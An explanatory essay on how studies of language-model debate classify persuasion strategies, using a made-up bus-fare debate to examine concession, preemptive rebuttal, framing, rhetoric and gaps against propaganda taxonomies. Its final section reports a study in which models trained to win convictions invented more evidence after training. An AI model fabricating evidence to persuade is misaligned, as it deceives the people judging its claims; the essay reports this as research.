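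A debater could demand free buses, trains and taxis, then settle for free buses. This wouldn't be a gradual concession as Han and colleagues define it, because the persuader moves from the stronger claim to the milder one. The retreat is also a poor reason to accept the milder claim, since dropping the trains and taxis doesn't show that the city can afford free buses.

### Three meanings of "concession"

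The name "gradual concession" is confusing because the listener does the conceding. In most writing about argument, a speaker who makes a concession is admitting that the other side has a point. In a formal debate, to concede can also mean to lose. It helps to give each meaning its own name:

- stepwise agreement: the listener accepts a mild point and then a stronger one, which is what Han and colleagues mean;
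- granting a point: a speaker admits that the other side is right about something but keeps arguing for her own claim;
- giving up the claim: a speaker stops defending the position she started with.

All three can happen in one conversation. Suppose Nadia wants free buses and Owen doesn't. She begins by asking whether anybody should miss a hospital appointment because they can't afford the bus. "Of course not," Owen says, "but free buses would fill up with bored teenagers." His agreement with her mild first point is the first step in gradual concession.

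"You're right, some kids would ride around all evening," Nadia replies. "But patients would still get to the hospital. Couldn't we at least let people on low incomes travel free?" She grants a point by saying "you're right", but still argues for free buses as hard as before. Owen says he could accept free travel for people on low incomes. His acceptance of free buses for some people is the next step in the stepwise agreement.

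Nadia then makes the claim she has been leading up to, that letting everyone ride free would be simpler than checking people's incomes, which would take forms and staff. Owen disagrees and takes out the depot's accounts, which show that fares pay for the whole evening service. Nadia reads the page, admits she hadn't known this, and gives up her claim, saying that the city should keep its fares.

An annotator should label Nadia's questions as gradual concession even though the strategy failed, because the label records what the persuader tried. Owen was entitled to stop where he did, because agreeing that poor patients should travel free didn't commit him to paying for surgeons. Nadia needed a separate reason for that last step.

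Debate software has to distinguish conceding a point from conceding the debate. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a platform on which people and language models argue under formal rules. The software keeps a list of the claims each debater is committed to. Conceding adds one of the opponent's claims to a debater's list, and retracting removes one of the debater's own. A debater can concede a premise and carry on, but loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own.

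Under these rules, Nadia doesn't lose by admitting that teenagers would ride around all evening, but she does if she says the city should keep its fares. However, the models on this platform judge for themselves whether they have lost, and Robinson and colleagues warn that some may be more willing to concede than others. A model that mistook granting a point for giving up could report that it had lost when it hadn't.

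Other researchers use "concession" in only one of these senses, or in several at once. In a prompt from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (2026), a model may concede only when it is fully convinced and has no counterarguments left, and conceding means admitting that the opponent has won. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of replies on ChangeMyView, uses a single label for conceding points, offering compromises and finding common ground. Two studies that report on "concession" may therefore have counted different things.

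Han and colleagues' labelled sample about productivity also mixes the meanings of "concession". The model's text grants a point by calling the opponent's arguments valid, but the label appears on a later call for balance. That call may well be persuasive, but it doesn't match the definition, because nobody in the passage accepts a mild point first and no stronger claim follows. The strongest claim, that the current attitude to productivity is harmful, comes earlier.

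### Why grant a point at all?

*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) collects several explanations of why conceding a point to the other side could help a persuader. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman thought that a speaker who gives up some of her arguments has less to defend and shows that she is fair. Linguists add that conceding softens the disagreement, so the listener loses less face. They describe a concession as three moves, in which one speaker makes a point, the other acknowledges it, and the second speaker then makes a contrasting point.

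*Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) offers an explanation based on probability. People use background beliefs to judge evidence, such as whether a source is honest, so two reasonable people can hear the same figure and still disagree. If they first agree on the background belief, the figure should have a more similar effect on them.

Suppose Nadia and Owen agree that free fares have an 80 percent chance of attracting more passengers if Eastford's transport office is honest about its own results, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. After hearing the Eastford figure, Nadia is 90 percent sure that the office is honest and Owen is 30 percent sure. Nadia's probability that free fares will attract more passengers is then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75 percent, and Owen's is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45 percent. They are 60 points apart on the office's honesty and 30 points apart on free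 fares. In general, the gap on the claim equals the gap on the background belief multiplied by the difference that the belief makes to the claim's probability. Here that difference is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the gap on free fares is half the gap on honesty.

If Owen becomes 70 percent sure that the office is honest, his probability for free fares rises to 65 percent, and the gap shrinks to 10 points. But it also shrinks to 10 points if Owen's beliefs stay the same and Nadia's confidence in the office falls to 50 percent. Granting a point is more like this second case, because Nadia is accepting something that Owen already thinks. The model explains why people who share background beliefs disagree less, but not why Owen should begin to favor free fares. To explain that, Freeborn and colleagues rely on the psychological suggestion that listeners are less guarded with a speaker who shows that she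 shares their assumptions.

The best illustration comes from ChangeMyView, where a poster argued that a well-paid unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one with lower pay. One reply began by telling him that he hadn't properly considered happiness, and it failed. A successful reply began by partly agreeing with him, saying that going from a fun job at $25,000 to a dull one at $70,000 probably would make a person happier. It then argued that beyond a comfortable income, extra money matters less and loving your work matters more. The writer granted the poster's premise and then showed that it held in fewer cases than he thought.

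Freeborn and colleagues found that, of ten strategies, conceding and compromising was the strongest positive predictor of a changed mind across 3,051 of the forum's discussions. Musi and colleagues used the same collection of discussions and found that successful and unsuccessful replies granted points about equally often. But they defined concession much more narrowly, looking only for a speaker agreeing with an earlier point in sentences containing "but", "though", "however" or "while". Freeborn and colleagues had a language model label "each reply", and they don't specify whether that includes replies by the original poster. If it does, some of the concessions could be posters admitting that they were wrong, which would predict a changed mind without having helped to cause it.

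### Preemptive rebuttal

Han and colleagues define preemptive rebuttal as anticipating and addressing counterarguments while making your case, which makes it harder for the other side to object later. In their example, the persuader reassures somebody who might find a new system complex by saying that the training takes less than an hour. A persuader for free buses could say, "You might worry that the buses will fill up with people sheltering from the rain. Eastford had the same worry and put on extra staff for the first winter, but they had nothing to do."

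The Greek name for preemptive rebuttal is prolepsis, which means taking something beforehand. The *Rhetoric to Alexander*, a handbook from the fourth century BC, advises speakers to anticipate the audience's criticisms and the opponents' arguments. An Athenian prosecutor spoke first and often had only one speech, so he had to answer the defense before hearing it.

A persuader who guesses an objection wrong could give the listener a worry she never had, for example by saying "You may be worried about needles on the seats." Han and colleagues' persuader predicts objections itself, but a separate program helps by estimating how strongly the listener agrees with each one. In one example, the persuader argues against the office of vice president of the United States. The program estimates the listener's agreement at 7 out of 8 for the point that a vice president can take over if the president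 dies, and at 4 out of 8 for the point about casting the deciding vote in the Senate.

Psychologists have studied the same choice under the name of two-sided messages. A one-sided message gives only the case for a claim. A two-sided message also mentions the case against it, and may or may not refute it. For free buses, the three versions might be:

| Type of message | Example |
|---|---|
| One-sided | "Free buses would get more people to the hospital." |
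| Two-sided, without refutation | "Free buses would cost the city money, but they would get more people to the hospital." |
| Two-sided, with refutation | "People say free buses would cost too much, but collecting the fares eats up most of what they bring in." |

Only the last version is a preemptive rebuttal. The middle version concedes a point and then mentions a benefit, leaving the listener to decide which matters more.

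Near the end of the Second World War, Carl Hovland and other psychologists working for the US Army played soldiers one of two radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would last at least two more years. One talk gave only the arguments for this view, and the other also gave arguments against it. The two-sided talk worked better on men who had expected a shorter war, while the one-sided talk worked better on men who already agreed. Later reviews of many experiments found that two-sided messages tend to persuade more than one-sided ones if they refute the opposing arguments, but not if they only mention them. Musi and colleagues cite a similar study of written arguments, in which readers rated texts higher if they presented and rebutted the other side. Adding a concession before the rebuttal didn't make readers think the argument was any better.

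The psychologist William McGuire wanted to know how to make a belief survive a later attack. He compared it to vaccination. A person raised in a germ-free place may look healthy but has no resistance, and he thought the same was true of beliefs that nobody ever questions. In the early 1960s he tested this with what he called cultural truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. His inoculation theory works like this:

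1. The person holds a belief but has never had to defend it, so she has had neither the motive nor the practice.
2. She learns that the belief is open to attack. McGuire called this threat, and it gives her a motive.
3. She meets a weakened attack, usually one or two objections with a refutation of each. These are the equivalent of the dead or feeble virus in a vaccine.
4. She starts preparing defenses of her own.
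5. When a strong attack comes later, she gives up less of her belief than somebody without the preparation.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis found that refuting a few objections in advance protected people much better than giving them more reasons for what they already believed. It also protected them against objections that the preparation hadn't covered. The second result is the best evidence for the comparison with vaccines, because people couldn't have resisted those objections simply by remembering the right answer.

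This does not apply directly to the debates that Han and colleagues studied. McGuire was protecting beliefs that people already held, whereas Han and colleagues set up their listeners to disagree with the claim at the start, with average agreement between 18 and 33 percent. Answering a doubter's objections before she voices them may still help, but it is more like treating a patient than vaccinating one. Inoculation would be relevant after the persuader had won, if she wanted the listener to stay convinced when somebody else argued for keeping the fares.

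### Reading the rest of the conversation

If Nadia says, "Some people think free buses would fill up with teenagers, but Eastford had no such trouble," her rebuttal is preemptive if Owen hasn't yet complained about teenagers and ordinary if he has. Her sentence alone doesn't show which it is. Han and colleagues' productivity sample blurs this distinction, because its "preemptive rebuttal" answers arguments that the opponent seems to have made already.

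Musi and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they asked crowdworkers to find concessions. They wanted only those in which a writer agreed with something another person had actually said, but each worker saw just one or two sentences. In a trial, workers also marked concessions to imaginary opponents and to common knowledge. The researchers then taught workers to look for verbal clues. "I agree" and "I understand" suggest a real exchange, while "of course" and "sure" often introduce something everyone knows.

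Agreement between the workers was still only fair, with a kappa of 0.31 in one set of examples and 0.22 in another (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Missing context probably wasn't the only cause. Workers also had trouble with sentences like one that denied a war was worth the suffering but called it "a little disingenuous" to say that nothing good came of it. The writer used the first half to limit the attack, not really to agree.

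Identifying a gradual concession takes even more context, because the persuader may spread it over several turns. "Nobody should miss a hospital appointment because of a bus fare" is just an opinion until she builds on it. For a common ground appeal, the annotator needs to know whether the listener accepts the shared point. If Owen has spent ten minutes arguing the opposite, "We both know that fares are a tax on the poor" is only an assertion phrased as common ground.

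Unusually, Han and colleagues told GPT-4o that it would receive the persuader's private thoughts as well as its speech. The persuader writes these thoughts before it speaks, and is supposed to use them to recap the conversation, analyze the listener's attitude and plan its next move. A plan to begin with something mild could reveal a gradual concession that the listener would never notice. But the instructions to GPT-4o don't mention the listener's replies. If GPT-4o didn't see them, it had to rely on the persuader's account of what the listener had said.

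## Framing and rhetoric

Framing and rhetoric are both about how a persuader presents a point. An annotator can often recognize them in a single sentence, without knowing what the listener has said, but has to imagine how else the persuader could have presented the same point.

### Framing

Han and colleagues define framing effects as influencing how someone interprets facts by presenting them differently, for instance as positive or negative, or as a problem or an opportunity. In their example, the speaker says that a theory "opens new future directions" instead of saying that it has flaws. In the bus debate, an opponent might say that free buses would use 2 percent of the city's budget, and a persuader could answer that 98 percent would still be left for everything else.

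The most famous experiment on this kind of rewording is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 students read about the lives each program would save, and another group of 155 read about the deaths.

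| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved (72 percent chose this) | One-in-three chance of saving all 600, otherwise nobody (28 percent) |
| Lives lost | 400 people die (22 percent chose this) | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do (78 percent) |

Both groups had the same choice, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (600 ÷ 3). Yet most students preferred the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

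Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a starting point, which the wording can change. People who read "saved" tend to compare the outcome with everyone dying, while people who read "die" tend to compare it with everyone living. Tversky and Kahneman also propose that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before, so saving 600 people feels better than saving 200, but not three times as good.

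A square root behaves this way, so it can represent how good or bad a number of lives feels. Saving 200 people for certain scores √200, or about 14.1. The gamble scores a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain outcome looks better. For deaths, the certain outcome scores −√400, or −20, and the gamble scores two thirds of −√600, or about −16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. Tversky and Kahneman's full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains, but this reversal doesn't require either.

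Other information can weaken the effect. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) repeated the disease problem with his own students. When the programs were described in terms of lives saved, 68 percent chose the certain one, compared with 24 percent when they were described in terms of deaths, a gap of 44 points. For other students, he labelled one program as the Democrats' and the other as the Republicans'. The gap shrank to 15 points when the certain program came from the student's own party, and to 11 when it came from the other party. Druckman also cites studies in which the effect tended to disappear when people had to give a reason for their choice, as they often do in a debate.

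### The same facts or different ones

Druckman distinguishes two kinds of framing. Equivalency framing puts the same information in different words, such as "5 percent unemployment" and "95 percent employment". Emphasis framing draws attention to one relevant consideration instead of another. A politician discussing a Ku Klux Klan rally, for example, might talk about free speech or about public safety.

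An annotator can tell a reframing from a new claim by asking whether one statement could be true while the other was false. "Free buses would use 2 percent of the budget" and "free buses would leave 98 percent of the budget" are equivalent, because neither can be true without the other. A persuader who moves from the budget to "free buses would clear the traffic outside the school" has made a new claim, because a traffic count could prove it wrong without affecting the cost. The listener may need new evidence to judge it.

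This difference also affects how we should interpret a listener's change of mind. If she supports an economic program when she hears "95 percent employment" and opposes it when she hears "5 percent unemployment", we can't easily tell what she wants. But if she supports the rally until someone mentions public safety, she may have decided that safety matters more. Druckman therefore thinks that emphasis framing doesn't show that preferences are arbitrary, though he discusses the worry that politicians could use it to manipulate people.

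It can be hard to establish that two wordings are equivalent. In surveys from the mid-1970s, 44 to 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but about 22 percent would "forbid" it. Most people would probably agree that the two phrases mean the same thing. Surveys have also found more support for government assistance to "poor people" than to "people on welfare". Some researchers treat this difference as another effect of wording, but Druckman points out that many poor people aren't on welfare, so the two questions may be about different groups.

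Han and colleagues define framing as presenting facts differently, but their example fails the test of equivalence because it also adds a claim. A theory can have flaws that lead nowhere, so "it opens new directions" needs its own support.

Entman (1993) uses a much broader definition in *Framing*. He says that framing a situation means selecting parts of it and making them more noticeable in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, who is to blame or what to do about it. His example is American news coverage during the Cold War, which often treated a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, their "atheistic aggression" as wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

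A persuader could frame the bus debate in the same way. She might present lonely pensioners as the problem, fares as the cause and free buses as the remedy. An opponent might say that the real problem is late buses, that the company can't afford enough drivers to run them on time, and that higher fares would pay for more drivers. The persuader would then look for figures on how often pensioners leave the house, and the opponent for figures on punctuality.

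Emphasis framing is therefore hard to separate from choosing evidence. Nobody can mention everything about buses, so an annotator who counts every choice of subject as framing will find it in nearly every argument. Entman's definition at least excludes some sentences, because he notes that many don't define a problem, explain it, judge it or suggest a remedy. "The number 9 stops at the hospital" might be one of them.

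Entman interprets the disease experiment as a case of selection, because "200 people will be saved" draws attention away from the 400 who die. Druckman treats the two versions as equivalent because the listener can work out the deaths by subtraction. But a speaker who mentions only the people saved is still choosing what to emphasize.

A persuader's omissions may matter as much as what she includes, and an annotator can easily miss them. Entman cites the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. The news presented a choice between going to war immediately and trying sanctions first, then probably going to war later. It rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Similarly, someone who reads a debate about whether to keep fares or abolish them may not notice that nobody has suggested halving them.

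A workable rule would be to use the framing label only when a persuader redescribes a fact already under discussion, or when the annotator can write an equivalent description that would make the fact look better or worse. "We'd still have 98 percent" would meet both conditions. A new fact about traffic would get the evidential label. This rule would exclude many of the frames that interest Entman, but it would stop the label from applying to almost everything.

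### Six kinds of rhetoric

Han and colleagues define rhetoric as "linguistic tricks" or figures of speech and list six kinds. Their example is the rhetorical question "Isn't it time we finally turned our dreams into a powerful reality?"

| Device | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | Describes one thing as if it were another | "Fares are a locked gate on the road to the hospital." |
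| Analogy | Compares two things to make a point about one of them | "Nobody pays to ride an elevator, so why pay to ride a bus?" |
| Rhetorical question | Makes a statement in the form of a question | "Do we really want sick people to walk to hospital?" |
| Hyperbole | Exaggerates, without expecting anyone to take it literally | "You need a degree in mathematics to buy a day ticket." |
| Repetition | Uses the same words again for emphasis | "Fares keep people from work. Fares keep people from their friends." |
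| Patterned wording | Arranges words in a noticeable shape, such as a balanced contrast | "The rich drive past the bus stop, and the poor walk past it." |

A rhetorical question can have the same wording as a real one. "How much would free buses cost?" is a real question if the speaker wants to know, but may be rhetorical if she has just shown that they would cost very little. A question can also take something for granted, like the remark about wasting money on ticket inspectors. In *The New Rhetoric* (1969), Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca give the example of asking someone in court what he did at a certain place on a certain day. If he answers, he accepts that he was there.

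### Argument or decoration

The word "tricks" suggests that rhetoric only adds polish to an argument. This view has a long history. *A Place for Figures of Speech in Argumentation Theory* (2009) traces the separation between a rhetoric of figures and a rhetoric of argument back to Petrus Ramus, a sixteenth-century French scholar.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca wanted to reunite style and argument. They thought a figure of speech could be part of an argument if it changed how the listener saw the subject, so that wording that had seemed strange at first came to seem normal. Otherwise it was only an embellishment, which the listener might admire as style.

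Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca give the example of Adam Smith's remark that an "invisible hand" leads a person who seeks only his own gain to serve the interests of society. The metaphor suggests that the harmony between private and public interests isn't a coincidence, and perhaps that some higher power has arranged it. They count the metaphor as part of the argument because a reader can recognize the force of that suggestion even if she rejects Smith's conclusion.

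On this view, an annotator can't tell from the text alone whether a figure of speech is argument or decoration, because that depends on the listener. The same metaphor could change how one councillor thinks about fares but seem merely decorative to another.

The art historian Georges Roque raises a different objection in *Persuasion, Visual Rhetoric and Visual Argumentation* (2014), arguing that a figure can influence people without giving them a reason. He recalls Phryne, a Greek courtesan on trial, probably for impiety. When her lawyer saw that he was losing, he pulled off her robe in front of the judges, who acquitted her. Her beauty persuaded them but was not evidence of her innocence. Roque also discusses an advertisement for Corsican wine that shows a grapevine in the shape of the island. It may help shoppers associate the wine with Corsica, but it gives them no reason to buy it.

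Roque thinks the same figure can both persuade and give a reason for a claim, so he doesn't rule out figures as arguments. His standard of whether a figure gives a reason is more useful for an annotator, who can look for one in the text without knowing how anyone responded to it.

An annotator can look for it by replacing the figure of speech with the plainest words for what it describes, adding nothing, and checking whether the persuader's case has lost a reason. "Fares are a locked gate on the road to the hospital" becomes "Fares stop some people from getting to hospital." The plain version gives the same reason for abolishing fares, so the metaphor was decoration. The remark about the mathematics degree becomes "Day tickets are confusing to buy", which also keeps the reason and is more accurate. Han and colleagues' question about turning dreams into reality gives no reason even before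 it is paraphrased.

Patterned wording is sometimes part of the argument. Suppose a persuader says, "When fares went up, passengers left; when fares come down, they'll return." An annotator who shortens this to "Lower fares will attract passengers" keeps the prediction but drops the evidence for it. The two halves of the original sentence match the inference from what happened when fares rose to what should happen when they fall. Fahnestock argues in *Figures of Argument* that scientists such as Mendel and Lavoisier relied on antithesis, the pairing of opposites, in making the case for their discoveries, and that parallel phrases can mirror a line of reasoning.

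The result of a paraphrase depends on how much of the original meaning the annotator includes. A plain version of Smith's sentence might say that people who seek their own gain often end up serving society, which leaves out the suggestion that this is no coincidence. One annotator might call that a lost reason and another a lost impression, so they would have to agree on the paraphrase before they could agree on the result.

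The test helps an annotator decide whether a sentence labelled as rhetoric should also have the evidential label. The result doesn't change whether the sentence counts as rhetoric, since a metaphor used to make an argument is still a metaphor.

### When an analogy is a reason

Analogies are the hardest of the six devices to classify, because comparing two things is an ordinary way of reasoning. "Eastford abolished its fares and bus trips rose, so trips would rise here too" is an argument from analogy, and few people would call it a figure of speech. *Indicators of Analogy Argumentation* (2002) gives a similar example, in which a writer predicts that ordinary people in Britain will one day live as the rich do now, because ordinary people now have the telephones, cars and foreign holidays that only the rich could afford fifty years earlier.

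Literal analogies compare things of the same kind, such as two cities or two half-centuries, while figurative analogies compare things from very different areas of life. According to *Metaphors are No Arguments, My Pretty Maiden* (2018), a figurative analogy compares relationships. A persuader who likens buses to elevators means that a bus is to a distant neighborhood what an elevator is to the tenth floor.

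Scholars disagree about whether a comparison like this is an argument in its own right. *The Maxims of Common Sense* (2021) treats it as a way of expressing another kind of argument, because the actual similarities between the two things aren't at issue. In the elevator comparison, that argument might be that a landlord pays for the elevator out of everybody's rent because it makes the whole building more useful, and that a city should pay for its buses for the same reason. *When Figurative Analogies Fail* (2010) accepts that figurative analogies can be sound arguments, and examines which ones are fallacious and in what contexts.

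An annotator would choose much the same label whether the reason is the comparison itself or a principle behind it. Without the elevator, the argument is only "Why pay to ride a bus?", which gives no reason, so the sentence should be labelled both rhetoric and evidential appeal. The reason may still be weak, because an elevator ride lasts a minute and costs the landlord almost nothing, while another busy bus route needs more vehicles and drivers.

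Metaphors raise the same difficulty. *Linguistically Sound Arguments Part II* (2002) notes that Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca called a metaphor a "condensed analogy". "Buses are the city's elevators" contains a whole comparison in five words, so an annotator has to spell out the comparison before deciding whether it gives a reason.

### How noticeable does wording have to be?

There may be no neutral wording to compare a statement with. Even "free buses" is a frame, because passengers wouldn't pay but taxpayers would, and an opponent might prefer "taxpayer-funded buses". Both descriptions are true, and an annotator who labelled both as framing would have to apply the label to almost every turn in the debate.

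Metaphors are just as common. Saying that fare collection "eats up" most of the money from fares is a metaphor, though most readers probably wouldn't notice it. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca say that a figure of speech must have a recognizable form and that the speaker must use it in an unusual way that attracts attention. Unlike the locked gate, "eats up" doesn't meet the second condition.

Whether an expression seems unusual depends on the audience and on the moment in a speech. After ten minutes of talk about locked gates, another one may seem ordinary. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also quote the ancient critic known as Longinus, who thought a figure works best when nobody recognizes it as one. If he was right, an annotator who labels only noticeable figures will miss some of the most effective ones.

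Han and colleagues' instructions don't specify how striking a metaphor or a favorable description must be before it counts. One annotator could label "eats up", while another could label only more striking metaphors, such as the locked gate. Both would be following the definition, but they could report very different amounts of rhetoric in the same debate.

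## Where the categories overlap and what they leave out

The nine categories describe different aspects of persuasion. Evidential, authority, emotional and social appeals are kinds of reason a persuader can offer. Common ground appeals, gradual concession and preemptive rebuttal are ways of handling a listener, while framing and rhetoric are ways of presenting a point. A persuader can do all three at once, so one sentence may belong to several categories.

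One sentence can belong to several categories, as in "You'll worry about the money, but Eastford's auditors found that its ticket machines were a leaky bucket, losing two thirds of what passengers put in." If the listener hasn't mentioned money, this is a preemptive rebuttal. It also contains an authority appeal (the auditors), an evidential appeal (the two thirds) and rhetoric (the bucket metaphor). These labels are compatible, and Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose "one or more" of the categories.

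Overlap causes trouble when two definitions cover the same feature of a sentence, because one annotator may give both labels and another only one.

### Pairs that are easy to confuse

Han and colleagues' instructions don't explain how to choose between similar categories. Annotators could settle many cases by asking questions like these.

| Pair | A sentence that could be either | Deciding question |
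|---|---|---|
| Evidential or authority | "The auditors say that fares barely cover the cost of collecting them." | Does the persuader rely on who said it, or only mention where the fact came from? |
| Authority or social | "Every transport planner in the county wants free buses." | Do these people matter because of what they know, or because there are so many of them? |
| Emotional or social | "You'll be the only councillor who voted to charge sick people." | Would the listener still have anything to fear if the vote were secret? |
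| Emotional or common ground | "It's unfair to charge a cleaner as much as a surgeon." | Does the persuader point out that the listener shares this value? |
| Framing or rhetoric | "Fares are a tax on being poor." | Does the favorable or unfavorable slant survive in plain words? |
| Common ground or gradual concession | "Surely we agree that sick people should get to hospital?" | Did the listener already accept this, or is the persuader asking her to accept it now, as a first step? |

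Some arguments fit more than one category. Han and colleagues' example of an authority appeal, in which the World Health Organization says that vaccination saves millions of lives a year, also fits their definition of an evidential appeal, which includes facts and statistics. The example should get both labels, because it would still state a checkable fact if the organization's name were removed, and it would still rely on the organization's standing if the number were replaced with a recommendation to vaccinate.

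Other researchers define an appeal to authority differently. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tells annotators to apply the label only if the writer uses the authority's weight to justify something, rather than just naming a source. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) applies its label only when the persuader offers no other evidence. By that rule, a persuader who quotes the city's transport engineer is appealing to authority. If she adds the engineer's passenger counts, the label no longer applies, even though some listeners may still believe the claim only because an engineer made it.

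Fear of exclusion belongs to two categories because Han and colleagues list fear under emotional appeals and fear of ostracism under social ones. An annotator who follows the wording literally will always give it both labels. Annotators can distinguish fear of other people's disapproval from other fears by asking whether the person would be just as afraid in a secret vote. For example, a councillor who is afraid of losing the last bus to her village would be.

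The Joint Research Centre counts an appeal to values, fear or popularity only if it supports some statement, even an implied one. "Free buses are the fair, democratic choice" uses admiring words without an argument, so the Centre's annotators would call it loaded language. They also distinguish making an appeal from reporting one. Someone who says "The bus company is trying to frighten pensioners" is criticizing the company rather than appealing to fear. Han and colleagues' instructions mention neither point.

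### The argument about productivity

Han and colleagues present their labelled paragraph about productivity as a typical case, and it shows how much depends on such choices. Alice is the persuader and Bob is the listener.

The part labelled preemptive rebuttal responds to arguments Bob has already given, so it isn't preemptive, and it is hardly a rebuttal. Alice calls his arguments valid, then asks him to consider that workplaces often pursue productivity for profit. That may explain why people value productivity, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to. On a stricter reading, Alice is granting a point. The nearest category is common ground, although she never says which premise or value she shares with Bob.

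Her point about stress and burnout keeps its evidential label unless the annotator requires a checkable fact. Her call for balance loses the concession label because she is moderating her own position and doesn't ask Bob to accept anything. It also isn't much milder than her original claim, since anyone who thinks productivity shouldn't come before everything else already thinks people should balance it with something.

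A strict annotator would therefore find an evidential appeal and perhaps a common ground appeal, while a generous one might find more than Han and colleagues did. Alice ends by mentioning well-being, which is a value and so could count as an emotional appeal. She also says balance would help people contribute to the economy, which could be common ground with someone who cares about output.

Alice is responding to Bob in all of these readings. They differ on whether she is anticipating what he will say, agreeing with him or leading him towards a conclusion, and the list has a separate category for each. Han and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o or a person labelled this paragraph. If GPT-4o applied the definitions as loosely elsewhere, its counts of preemptive rebuttal and gradual concession include arguments that don't fit those definitions.

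### How the nine compare with other lists

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares 23 persuasion techniques from an earlier list with its own list of 48 strategies by looking for each technique's closest counterpart. Thirteen of the 23 have a direct counterpart, seven have a partial one, and three have none. "Loaded language", for example, only partly matches "emotional appeal", because a writer can also stir emotions by describing a scene in neutral words.

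Social appeals are hard to place under Aristotle's logos, pathos or ethos. The Joint Research Centre describes an appeal to popularity as treating "everyone else" as an authority, which would put it under ethos, but a persuader can also cite popularity as evidence or use it to make the listener anxious. Gradual concession doesn't belong to any one of the three, because a persuader can lead someone step by step with statistics, sad stories or her own good name.

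Researchers who study propaganda use much longer lists. Dimitrov and colleagues defined 22 techniques for a competition to build programs that detect them in memes. Later researchers revised the list and grouped the techniques under six broad strategies. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) uses the six strategies, now divided into 25 techniques, to label parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and social media posts in Russian. The matches below are approximate.

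| Broad strategy | Techniques it includes | Closest of the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Appeals to authority, popularity, values, fear and group pride | Authority, social and emotional appeals (close match) |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded or vague language, exaggeration, repetition | Rhetoric and framing (partial) |
| Call | Slogans, phrases that shut down discussion | Rhetoric, for some slogans (partial) |
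| Simplification | Naming one cause when there are several, offering a false choice | None for the fault itself |
| Distraction | Misrepresenting an opponent's view, changing the subject | None |
| Attack on reputation | Name-calling, smears, guilt by association | None |

An annotator using the nine categories could still label some simplifications, but the label would not show that anything had been left out. For example, "Bus trips fell because fares rose" is an evidential appeal because it offers a cause as a reason. It would get the same label whether fares were the only cause or the city had also closed two routes.

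Two lists treat appeals to pity differently. Han and colleagues put empathy and fear together under emotional appeals. Piskorski and colleagues put appeals to fear and to values under justification, but appeals to pity under distraction. On their list, the appeal to pity for the pensioner counting her coins would be a distraction even if the fare really does keep her at home.

The propaganda lists also leave out honest statistics, shared premises, stepwise agreement and fair answers to objections. The lists' makers were looking mainly for faulty reasoning and emotional manipulation, while Han and colleagues wanted to describe whatever a model did to win a debate.

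### What an annotator can't record

The largest omission is attacks on people. In the text of 950 memes, Dimitrov and colleagues recorded 1,642 uses of their techniques. Name-calling, smears and casting doubt on someone's credibility made up 647 of these (39 percent), compared with 22 appeals to authority and five to popularity. Memes are an extreme case, but Piskorski and colleagues also found that attacks on reputation were one of the two most prominent strategies in the debates and posts they studied.

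Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose from the nine categories and gave it no "other" or "none of these" option. Language models may insult each other less often than politicians do, but GPT-4o would have had trouble reporting any insult that did occur, and might have labelled it an emotional appeal or rhetoric. A missing category can therefore raise the counts of the categories that remain.

Some attacks resemble preemptive rebuttals. Before Owen speaks, Nadia might say, "He's about to read you the depot's accounts, and he's never been honest about money." The Joint Research Centre calls this poisoning the well. Nadia anticipates Owen's speech but doesn't answer anything he might say in it.

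A persuader can also change the subject. If Nadia criticizes the waste in the fare system, Owen might reply, "What about the money you people spent on that statue?" The Joint Research Centre calls this whataboutism and classes it as distraction. It classes a charge of hypocrisy on the same topic as an attack on reputation. Owen would be making such a charge if he replied that Nadia wants to cut waste but voted for the new ticket machines. None of the nine categories describes either reply.

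Flattery might count as an emotional appeal if it plays on the listener's pride, as in "Anyone who reads a budget as carefully as you do will see that this works." But flattery like "What a lovely question" may only make the persuader more likable, and none of the nine categories covers likability.

The list includes threats only as a kind of emotional appeal, alongside humor and personal stories, so a warning and a threat get the same label. "If we keep raising fares, people will stop using the number 9" is a warning about something the persuader doesn't control, and it may be a good reason to abolish fares. "Vote for fares and I'll tell your wife about the casino" is a threat, because the persuader would cause the harm himself.

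The list also doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, which can matter when a model learns to persuade by trial and error. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to argue for convictions in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed set of evidence, so the researchers could check what the models had added. The models argued before a skeptical juror played by another model, and they invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. An annotator using the nine categories would probably label these inventions evidential appeals, so the models would appear to rely more on evidence after training.

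Wei and colleagues have separate labels for inventing evidence and for misrepresenting real evidence. These labels would be harder to use in an open debate, because the annotator would have to check each claim against outside sources instead of a short list.

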